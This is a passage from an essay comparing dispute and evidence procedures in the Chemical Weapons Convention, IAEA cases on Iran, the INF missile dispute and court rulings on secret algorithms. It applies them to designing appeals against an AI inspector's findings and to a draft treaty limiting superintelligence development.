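The accused state has only a narrow right to comment on the draft. It can identify information unrelated to chemical weapons that should not leave the Secretariat. It can also propose changes, which the Secretariat must adopt where possible, though it has discretion over them. The state replies to the findings later. The Director-General sends the Council both governments' written assessments and any other member's views, then circulates them all. By then the accuser has had the preliminary report for weeks, and its observer may have heard the findings on the spot.

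The Council does not receive all the evidence. The final report describes the team's work and findings "in a general way", and the Secretariat keeps the detailed evidence in an appendix under its own safeguards. This protects the inspected state's secrets from 40 other governments, but those governments must vote on a summary. If the accused state claims that the inspectors misread a measurement, the Council may have to rely on the Secretariat to say whether they did. An accused state with its own copy of the sample can at least give the Council something to compare with the inspectors' findings.

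### Twenty-eight votes

Both states may take part when the Council reviews the final report. The Council considers whether a breach has occurred, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to make one. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost of the inspection. A and B could copy this rule, since a company might otherwise demand inspections of a rival just to keep the rival's staff busy.

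A decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The treaty excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote on stopping an inspection but not from the vote on the verdict, so an accused state that sits on the Council can vote in its own favour. To block a decision, it needs 13 other members to oppose or abstain.

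If the Council finds a problem, it asks the state to fix it by a deadline. If the state fails, Article XII allows the Conference, on the Council's recommendation, to restrict or suspend the state's rights under the treaty until it complies. Where a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures. In particularly grave cases, it must also take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

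The treaty provides no appeal against the Council's decision. Article XIV covers disputes about its interpretation or application, including disputes between a state and the OPCW itself, and requires the parties to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. They can go to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The Council or the Conference can also ask that court for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's authorisation, but the accused state cannot insist on one. Unlike Kadi, who could make a European court examine the reasons for freezing his assets, a state that thinks the Council has misjudged the evidence must persuade the governments that voted against it.

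### A commission that hears only about leaks

The treaty has a separate Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. Its 20 members, four from each of the five regional groups, serve in a personal capacity. Those listed by the OPCW for 2023 to 2025 included a Russian, a Ukrainian, an Iranian and a Briton. The Commission hears disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality, disputes over confidentiality that two states agree to bring, and any that the Conference refers to it.

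Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), the complaint must describe the alleged breach, how somebody obtained the information, and what damage it caused or might cause. The other side has 30 days to respond. The Commission offers mediation first and can then hold a private hearing to establish the facts. Its final report states whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it caused, and recommends a remedy. The parties then tell the Commission whether they accept the recommendations. Arbitrators can rule only if both parties agree to arbitration. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* lists a newer version of the procedures, from November 2022.

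The Commission may ask the parties for non-confidential summaries of their arguments, and it puts confidential details in a classified annex to its report. A party can reject an outside expert who would need to examine its secrets. But these procedures do not give the Commission a role in deciding whether the inspectors were right. A state could prove that an inspector leaked its factory plans and still face the same finding about what the factory made.

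The Commission seems never to have heard a case. After the Commission's twentieth annual meeting, the OPCW (2018) reported that the members had held a simulated exercise, and that the Deputy Director-General thought them well equipped to fulfil their duties "if called upon". States may have had nothing serious to complain about, or seen little point in complaining. The treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by Secretariat staff. The Director-General investigates suspected leaks and can discipline the staff responsible or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution.

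### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain. Russia replied that Article IX allowed it ten days and asked for a sample of the substance, which Britain did not provide.

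Russia's point about the deadline had some support in the text, but Article IX is optional, since under the treaty states "should, whenever possible" consult first. Britain instead used a provision in Article VIII that lets a member ask the Secretariat for technical help. An OPCW team collected its own samples in Salisbury, and designated laboratories confirmed the British identification. In April the OPCW published a summary that did not name the chemical, and gave the full classified report to every member state, including Russia. The team had not tried to establish who made or used the poison.

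Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent, in the samples. The Director-General explained that the laboratory had found a BZ precursor in a control sample, which the OPCW had prepared to check the laboratories' work, and not in the samples from Salisbury. Lavrov may have been arguing in bad faith, but anyone who received one laboratory's results without knowing which samples were controls could make the same mistake. An accused party that receives test results also needs to know how the testers checked them.

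Russia had also proposed a joint British and Russian investigation, which Britain called perverse because it would give the suspect a part in the inquiry. The Council voted on the proposal on 4 April, with six members in favour, 15 against and 17 abstaining. Russia and Britain both sat on the Council and could vote.

The split-sample rule did not help Russia, because it gives the duplicate to the inspected state, which in Salisbury was Britain, the accuser. The rule works well for the case the treaty's drafters had in mind, in which the suspect's own factory is inspected. An agreement on AI should give the accused party a copy of the evidence, or access to it through a trusted expert, wherever the inspector found it. In the dispute between the two developers, this would matter for anything A supplied, since B already has its own records.

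A British public inquiry, which heard some of its evidence in closed session, concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the attack.

### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Reports of further attacks soon followed, but no state asked for a challenge inspection. The Director-General set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, on terms he had agreed with the Syrian government in an exchange of letters. According to the International Peace Institute, the mission could establish what had happened but not who was responsible.

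In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Two years later the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Some of its strongest evidence came from samples of a sarin precursor that the OPCW had kept from the stocks Syria declared in 2013. Laboratories found matching chemical markers in the sarin from the attack. Syria could hardly dispute where the reference samples had come from, because it had declared the chemical itself, but it could still argue that somebody else had obtained some of its stock.

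Russia vetoed the joint team's renewal, and in June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 for the Secretariat to identify perpetrators itself. Syria and Russia objected that the treaty gave the OPCW no such power. The treaty does require inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. The objection was serious because naming a government goes further, but the treaty gave Syria no way to take it to court on its own.

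In April 2020 the new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria, which had refused to deal with the team, dismissed the report as politically motivated. Russia complained that the investigators had relied on remote interviews and on samples handled by unreliable people. Such evidence is weaker than what inspectors gather on site, but Syria had little basis to complain because it had kept the investigators out.

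The penalty then followed the steps in the treaty. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any chemical weapons it still had. The decision received 29 votes, one more than it needed. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office. The suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had done what the Council required. Syria remained bound by the treaty.

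An objection to another finding came from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a chlorine-based chemical had been used as a weapon in Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018. An engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, then leaked. He thought it more likely that the two gas cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. An inquiry commissioned by the Director-General concluded in February 2020 that Henderson and another former inspector had breached confidentiality, and the Director-General said their views rested on incomplete information.

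The treaty's general inspection rules let inspectors attach differing observations to a report, but governments learned of Henderson's assessment through a leak, which made it look as if the OPCW wanted to hide it. In January 2023 the identification team, which had commissioned its own studies of how the cylinders fell, concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped them. Nobody can now re-examine the cylinders. Syria kept them, moved them despite an OPCW request not to, and reported in 2021 that an attack on a military site had destroyed them. An agreement that leaves evidence with the accused party should also require a sealed copy to be kept elsewhere.

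Rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, and his successors promised to dismantle what remained of the chemical weapons programme. The Secretariat then had 19 unresolved questions about Syria's 2013 declaration. OPCW teams returned in March 2025 and visited both declared and undeclared sites, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 other places might need checking. This supports the Secretariat's long-standing complaint that the declaration was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about individual attacks, because looters and Israeli air strikes had damaged some sites before inspectors could reach them. By the end of 2025 the OPCW had announced no correction to its findings on responsibility.

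### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's dispute steps to AI. The draft agreement would cap the computing power used to train AI models and restrict some research, to delay superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people can develop it safely.

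Article XI of the draft requires a party that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the Convention's ten days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for help or for a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can go as far as military force.

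This Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision, so if China accused the United States, the American delegate could apparently veto the verdict. The draft leaves "proactive" undefined, so a ruling on a complaint might count as reactive and fall outside the consensus rule. In that case the draft would contain no voting rule for verdicts, and a two-member council would split one against one.

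Under the draft, an accused superpower could stop the process much earlier, because a challenge inspection also needs the Council's consensus, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. By contrast, an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless 31 uninvolved or friendly states stop it. The draft requires access within 24 hours, compared with 108 hours for a chemical site, but the 24 hours start only once the Council has called for the inspection. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

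Excluding the accused member would not solve the problem, because the accuser would then be the only judge. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, each superpower runs its own verification, drawing on its intelligence services, and keeps the right to act on what it finds. Catching a superpower cheating therefore does not depend on the Council. They hope the procedure will be quick enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting. But if China were sure the United States would veto the ruling, it would have little reason to wait.

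The veto also harms an innocent superpower. If the United States had kept its promises and China insisted otherwise, the Council could not clear the United States without China's agreement, and the accusation would stay open indefinitely. A third member could break the tie, but each side would worry about who else had influence over that member. The two might more easily agree to let independent experts decide the factual question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and keep the veto for penalties.

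Countries that are not on the Council would have a different complaint, because they have no veto and the two superpowers could convict them together. The draft allows the Council to invite additional parties to its discussions but gives the accused no right to attend. Articles X and XI also give the accused no right to comment on a draft report or receive a copy of the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state all three rights, so the draft omits much of the Convention's protection for the accused while keeping its tools for the accuser.

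### Only what is pertinent, or everything

The draft also has two conflicting rules about secrets. Under Article X, inspectors must protect the inspected party's sensitive information and pass the Council only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the coalition's technical body, which coordinates inspections, must share everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered with the United States and China, the two states that make up the Council.

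Both rules can hold if inspectors discard unrelated secrets before they report to the technical body. The draft does not specify whether the inspectors belong to that body or what happens to their notes. If an inspector files full notes with it, a rival superpower is entitled to read them. An inspected country would have to rely on each inspector to leave out unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead restricts what passes from the Secretariat to governments. Secretariat staff handle information on a need-to-know basis and may not pass secrets to any outside state.

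Informants would be in more danger than trade secrets. The draft requires the technical body to protect their identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary. Yet if a researcher in Shanghai reported a secret training run to the technical body, the rule against withholding anything would entitle the Chinese government to the report. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and an exception would be easy to write, but it would give the technical body a reason to withhold other things, which each superpower would want to check.

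An AI inspector could reduce the conflict by filtering the records before any person sees them. If a sealed run releases only the finding, the technical body can hand over everything it has without exposing the inspected country's secrets. But the technical body would then have nothing that could help anyone dispute the finding, so the inspected country would have to keep the records and the inspector's encrypted log for a possible appeal.

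### The steps applied to company B

A could first ask B how its managers approve purchases above the set value, without mentioning the informant, and give it ten days to answer. If B replied that managers discuss every such purchase in a meeting, the AI inspector could later compare the records with that answer. The question would also warn B, so the agreement should require B to file new commitments every week or month, before any question arrives.

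If A then asked for a challenge inspection, the treaty would require it to give its reasons, which might expose the informant. Requiring only a minimum gist would be safer than requiring "all appropriate information". If the inspection could proceed unless a neutral body found the request abusive, A would not have to prove much at this stage. The risk that A would have to pay would protect B against fishing expeditions.

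B would need managed access less than a chemical factory does, because the AI inspector carries nothing away. B might still want to exclude its lawyers' letters or its staff's medical records, but excluding too much could hide the minutes that would clear B. It should be able to add excluded records later, if it had already committed to them.

The draft finding should go to B first, with the list of 40 purchases and the reasons. The treaty gives the accuser the preliminary findings within days, partly because an international team cannot easily keep a discovery of nerve gas from a worried neighbour. Purchase approvals are less urgent. Suppose B used its 20 days to find minutes showing that managers had discussed 25 of the purchases at length, and the inspector read them and reduced the total to 15. If A received only the final number, it might suspect that B had persuaded the inspector to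 lower it. The deciding body should therefore receive both versions and B's reply. B's requests to remove trade secrets should go through separately, as they do under the treaty.

The deciding body should also see the detailed evidence that the OPCW keeps in its appendix. Sharing a state's military secrets with 41 governments is too risky, but three arbitrators could read 40 purchase records without much risk to B. Neither A nor B should have a vote. If they decided by consensus between themselves, as in the draft superintelligence agreement, B could block any finding against it and A could stop B from clearing its name.

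A complaint that the inspection had leaked B's prices should go to a different panel, on its own timetable, so that B would have no incentive to allege a leak just to delay the verdict. The OPCW is not liable for damage from leaks, but whoever ran the inspector should be, because a company whose prices have leaked to a competitor needs compensation more than a report.

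## Accusations that rest on a rival's intelligence

An intelligence service that shares a file copied by a spy usually does so on condition that the recipient passes it to nobody else, because the contents might show who copied it. An inspectorate that agrees may have to accuse a state on evidence it cannot hand over, whereas chemical weapons inspectors can give the accused state half of a sample. The IAEA has worked under that secrecy condition in Iran's case since 2005.

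### Iran's "alleged studies"

In 2005 a member state told the Agency about a collection of documents on secret weapons research in Iran. It included more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, as well as some videos. The documents described a project to make "green salt" (a uranium compound produced on the way to enrichment), tests of high explosives, and a redesigned nose for Iran's Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload. The Agency called them the "alleged studies". DefenceTalk described the material Iran saw as mainly American intelligence.

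In early 2008 the Agency showed Iran electronic versions of some of the documents, and Iran answered with a 117-page paper. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2008) reports that Iran confirmed some of the information was accurate but called the documents forged, pointing to faults in their form and format. Iran added that it could not prove the forgery because nobody had given it copies. The Agency said it regretted that it could not provide any.

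Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that November that he still regretted this. He asked the states that had supplied the documents to let him share them, but they did not. In 2009 Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia criticised them for it at the Board, according to a leaked American cable (WikiLeaks, *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA293*, 2009). In another leaked cable (WikiLeaks, *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA282*, 2009), the Agency official Herman Nackaerts maintained that Iran had seen enough.

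Each side was partly right. Iran did not need a copy to say whether a named engineer had worked on the missile's nose, and the Agency had asked it to mark which details were true and which were invented. But to show that a letter was fake, Iran would have wanted to compare the letter's reference number, stamp and signature with its own registers, and seeing the letter on a screen is a poor substitute for having a copy.

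Iran had a second reason not to answer, because proving that its missile work was conventional, as it claimed, would have involved its conventional missile secrets. In a September 2009 letter, its envoy complained that Agency staff wanted to discuss missiles and explosives with Iranian military personnel, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear Agency Demanding Iranian Missile Blueprints* (2009). The Agency had offered to work out a way for Iran to make its case while protecting those secrets, but the two never agreed on one.

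The charge of forgery was plausible. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the Agency letters suggesting that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The Agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, found that the form, contents and signatures did not match, and told the Security Council that they were not authentic. It could check the letters because it had copies and could ask Niger's government, their supposed author, for samples.

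Iran's objections to form were weaker. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), a critical account, the letters lacked the security markings expected on military secrets. An official conceded that this could damage their credibility but said it was "not a killer argument", since the states that supplied them might claim to have removed the markings. Those states may have done so, but Iran had no way to check.

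### "Overall, credible"

In September 2009 the IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) stated that the Agency had "no concrete proof" of an Iranian weapons programme, past or present. Two years later, under a new Director General, Yukiya Amano, the Agency judged the information to be "overall, credible" and gave its reasons in an annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011).

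The Agency had met several times with the state that supplied the original documents to ask about its forensic tests and underlying sources. It had also received financial records, travel details and other material from more than ten member states. Its own staff had added satellite images and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. The Agency wrote that all this material agreed on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates.

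Agreement among the sources is weaker evidence than it seems. The Agency called its sources independent, but a reader cannot tell whether two of the ten states had received the same report from a third. Some of the checks also confirmed only the harmless part of a claim. For example, the Agency established through three separate sources, including the man himself, that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He was ostensibly there to help make tiny industrial diamonds, and the three sources don't settle whether he was also helping with a bomb.

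The most serious claim about explosives came from only one member state, which reported that in 2003 Iran had set off a hemispherical charge of a type useful in a nuclear weapon. The Agency confirmed that the design existed and learned that some nuclear weapons use it. It noted that the charge was the right size for the missile payload in the "alleged studies". That match is what a real programme would produce, but a forger who had both sets of papers could also have produced it.

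In December 2015 the Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 that did not go beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. It also found that the "green salt" design was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. Either a forger or an unskilled contractor might produce such a design, and the Agency did not call it a forgery. The Board then closed the matter.

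### Uranium in a warehouse

The Iran case reopened after Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had hidden nuclear equipment in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district. This time the Agency could check the accusation on the ground. In February 2019 its inspectors took samples at the warehouse and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had never declared. Iran did not explain them to the Agency's satisfaction. It later suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated the site, but gave no evidence.

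In 2020 inspectors found uranium particles at two more sites, Varamin and Marivan. According to the 2011 annex, Iran had carried out its large explosive tests in the Marivan region. Iran replied that the particles could have come from a mine that a Soviet organisation once operated there. In 2023 the Agency accepted this as a possible explanation and dropped its questions about the particles, although it still believed that Iran had tested explosives at the site. Without a sample to discuss, Iran could not have cleared up even that part of the suspicion.

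In May 2025 the Agency reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at the Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian sites. The case over Lavisan-Shian relied more on documents, because Iran had cleared that site in 2003 and 2004. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over such sites amounted to noncompliance. Iran had a harder time dismissing particles that international inspectors had collected on its territory than a stolen archive, which it could call Israeli propaganda.

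Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency, and its officials said that the Board's vote had prepared the way for the attack. In November 2025 the Agency reported that it had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. In February 2026 it reported that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed enrichment plants.

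### A missile without a name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so the two countries had no inspectors to send when they later disagreed over a Russian cruise missile. In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had tested a missile in the banned range. It did not name the missile or say when or where the test took place, and Russia replied that the accusation was unfounded and lacked detail.

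The details came out over the next four years. In 2017 the State Department disclosed that it had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Late that year an American official publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia could no longer claim not to know which missile the Americans meant. It acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was within the treaty's limits.

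In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the range of its 9M729 missile. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even over long distances. According to Coats, Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together, the tests would have shown how far the missile could fly and that it worked from a truck. The Dutch government told its parliament that month that its own intelligence confirmed the violation, and in December NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation.

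Russia responded in January 2019 by showing foreign officers the missile's container and launcher and giving its maximum range as 480 kilometres. The Americans and most of their allies stayed away, objecting that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

Each release had narrowed the argument, and by 2019 the dispute was over how far the missile had flown in certain tests. The American tracking data that could have settled this stayed secret. The United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if true, means the Americans were right about the range.

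Russia, like company B, had its own records of what it had done, so it could tell from a name and a few coordinates what the Americans were talking about. A neutral state could not judge the accusation from those details and had to choose between American and Russian assurances.

### Three documents and perhaps one source

In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, an American appeals court, considered how much such assurances are worth. Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur who had fled China, was living in a camp in Afghanistan when American aircraft bombed it in October 2001. He ended up at Guantanamo, where three military officers ruled that he was an enemy combatant, though they did not find that he had fought anyone. They reasoned that a leader of a Uighur group ran the camp, that the group was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and that it was engaged in hostilities against the United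 States or its allies.

The last two steps depended mainly on four classified intelligence reports. Parhat could not read them, but his lawyers had security clearances and could. Their access did not help much, because the reports described events that had "reportedly" happened and almost never identified who had reported them.

The government argued that several claims were reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. The judges quoted Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which a character insists that whatever he says three times is true. Many of the repeated claims used identical wording, so the later documents might have copied the earlier ones. Parhat's lawyers also gave good reason to think that some of the claims came from the Chinese government, his declared enemy. The government also argued that its departments would not have put unreliable claims in intelligence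 documents. The court thought this came close to treating whatever the government said as true.

In two instances the officers could compare the reports with outside information, and they questioned one statement and doubted the other. The court could not know how many other statements would have failed the same check, so it ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or give him a new hearing. It did not require the government to name its sources to him. The government could disclose a very sensitive source to the judges alone or find some other way to let them assess it.

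### What a tip can support

The judges pointed to search warrants as an example. An American judge can issue a warrant on a tip from an unnamed informant if other information gives a substantial basis for believing it. Corroboration can then take the place of disclosure, because the prosecution builds its case on what the police find, and the defendant can contest that evidence without knowing who gave the tip. Turquzabad followed the same pattern, except that Netanyahu announced the tip publicly.

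The supporting information has to bear on the accusation itself. In *Florida v J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found the gun. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the matching shirt showed only that the caller could describe a person, which any passer-by could have done. Similarly, Iran's confirmation of names and organisations shows only that whoever wrote the documents knew something about Iran's defence industry, as a hostile intelligence service would.

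### The informant's tip about company B

A gist of what the informant heard the team's head say would come close to identifying the informant. A and B could avoid the problem by agreeing that the AI inspector may use a tip to choose which records to open, but may base a finding only on B's own records.

A would then give the tip to an intake officer, who would turn it into a search, for example of all one team's purchases between April and June. Neither the AI inspector nor the arbitrators would see the tip. An inspector that had read it might interpret every quick approval with the tip in mind, and arbitrators who had read it would be in the same position as the officer who read the secret report on Inspector Kanda.

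The tip would still influence the result by directing the search. Suppose the team made 200 of the 2,000 purchases. At an error rate of one in fifty, the inspector would report about four breaches among them by mistake, and A could present these as proof that the informant was right. The inspector should apply the same test to 200 purchases picked at random from other teams. If the test flagged 40 of the team's purchases and four of the others, the difference would need explaining. If it flagged about 40 in each group, either the whole company had broken the rule or the test was flagging normal behaviour. B would also see that the inspector had looked at several teams, which would help to hide the informant's identity.

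A might add a supplier's salesman and a former employee to its list of sources, but both might have heard the story from the informant. Under this rule, the number of tips makes no difference to the finding. The same caution applies to B's own records. If the finance system and the audit log both copy the approval time from the purchasing system, the three matching times count as only one piece of evidence. A calendar entry or an email written before the approval would be separate evidence.

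The informant might also have created the evidence. Anyone in the team with authority to approve purchases could approve a dozen of them within seconds and then report the pattern. Commitments would not reveal this, because nobody would have altered the records afterwards. One safeguard would be to repeat the count while leaving out each manager's approvals in turn, and to accept the finding only if it holds every time. This test treats all the managers alike, so it would not identify the informant. It would miss two people colluding, and it would wrongly clear B if a single manager had made all the illegal approvals, so the arbitrators might investigate further if the finding fails the test.

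A could easily submit false tips to learn about B's business. If a tip directed the inspector to B's purchases from one supplier in May, even the number of records read would reveal something. The officer could refuse searches that follow a supplier or a product instead of a possible breach, and the inspector could report only the finding. A could also have to pay for an inspection if it knew the tip was false, as an abusive accuser may under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Charging for honest mistakes would be risky, because A might then ignore informants who were right but unsure. After several failed tips, it would be better to narrow the search that the next one can trigger.

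Some guilty companies would escape. If the head of the team had scheduled sham meetings, the calendar would look normal and the informant's word might be the only evidence. The problem would be worse between rival states, since a secret data centre would not appear in the declared records at all. Human inspectors would have to follow the tip to a site, as they did at Turquzabad. If they found nothing or could not get in, the accuser would have only its private intelligence. It could leave the agreement, as the United States did in 2019, but it could not ask the deciding body for a verdict.

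## Re-checking an AI inspector's finding without opening the records

If a finding may rest only on B's own records, the main danger to an innocent B is that the AI inspector misreads them. B needs a way to show the mistake without giving A the records, and the deciding body needs a way to test the inspector without relying on its operator's claims. Courts have faced a similar problem when an accusation came from software whose workings were a trade secret.

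### Scores the teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district judged its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software it kept secret from both the teachers and the district. In 2012 the district made a low score a ground for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

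In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the school district's request to have the case thrown out. The district did not check teachers' scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The union's expert also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district would not promptly correct mistakes either, because changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

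Smith relied on *Banks* (1982). In that case, the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after finding traces of cocaine in their urine, but it no longer had the samples. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had questioned its director. The appeals court held that they should also have been able to run their own test, as a state can with its half of a chemical sample. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument in one respect, because there is no accepted test for "effectiveness" as there is for cocaine. Whether an AI "in effect" made a purchase is similarly vague.

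The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm can't meet the minimum of fairness, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" and let the company keep its secrets. British ministers face the same choice over closed material. The case never reached trial. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed in a settlement to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

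The teachers lost a different argument, that the scores measured teaching too poorly for the district to use. Smith answered that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He treated this separately from accuracy, by which he meant only whether SAS had used the right data and applied its own method correctly. An appeal for B has to cover both the inspector's accuracy in this sense and the soundness of its judgement.

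### Reading the code

New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use DNA evidence against Corey Pickett from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, argued that validation studies, which test a program on samples with known answers, were a better check than reading its source code. A Pennsylvania court had accepted this argument in 2012, and other courts followed. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, did not accept it. According to Criminal Legal News, the judges thought the later courts had relied on the Pennsylvania ruling without examining it. The New Jersey ruling let an independent expert study the code before the hearing on whether the evidence was admissible (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case*, 2021).

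Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes Judge Fasciale, who drew on failures in other programs to show that "software is not immune from error". One well-known failure involved a DNA program written by New York City's medical examiner. When a judge let a defence expert read its code in 2016, the expert found that it left some data out of its calculations, which users would not have known. In New Jersey, reviewers of the code in a breath-testing machine for drivers found an error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third sample. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court let the state keep using the machine but required a correction.

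B's expert could find errors of this sort in the ordinary program that selects the records, feeds them to the language model and counts the answers. But the model's judgement comes from billions of numerical parameters, which an expert can't read like code. Tests with known answers are the best evidence available for the model itself, although the New Jersey judges found such tests insufficient on their own. B should be able to set some of the tests, because the inspector's operator may not think of the situations in which B's records are misleading.

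### When courts presume the computer is right

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when the accused has to prove a computer wrong. Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system reported shortfalls in Post Office branches where no money was missing. Dillon reports over 900 wrongful cases in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. Some of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches went to prison.

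Until 2000, anyone using a computer's output as evidence in an English criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly. According to a UK government press release, Parliament repealed this requirement, and the common law has since presumed that a computer worked unless there is evidence to the contrary. The sub-postmasters had little chance of finding such evidence because Fujitsu kept the record of known faults, and the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, did not hand over everything defendants asked for. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in law enforcement, argued that developers and prosecutors should have to prove the software reliable.

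In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked whether to change the presumption. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, told Computer Weekly that "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate lives. According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, a reform would cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Responses were due by April 2025, and the government's page lists the call as closed but gives no outcome. Keir Starmer's government, which issued the call, ended in 2026.

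The distinction between generated and recorded evidence would also suit an agreement on AI. A time stamp in B's purchasing system is recorded, and the parties might presume it correct until somebody gives a reason to doubt it. The inspector generates the statement that an AI in effect made the decision, so A should have to show that the inspector is reliable before the deciding body relies on that statement. The operator should also log every known error and give B the log without waiting for a request, since B can't ask about errors it doesn't know exist.

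### A rule for machine evidence in American courts

American judges have tried to write the burden into a rule. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must help the court, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. A party might avoid those tests by offering an AI's conclusion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same four tests to the AI's output. The committee, which Furman chairs, published a first draft in August 2025.

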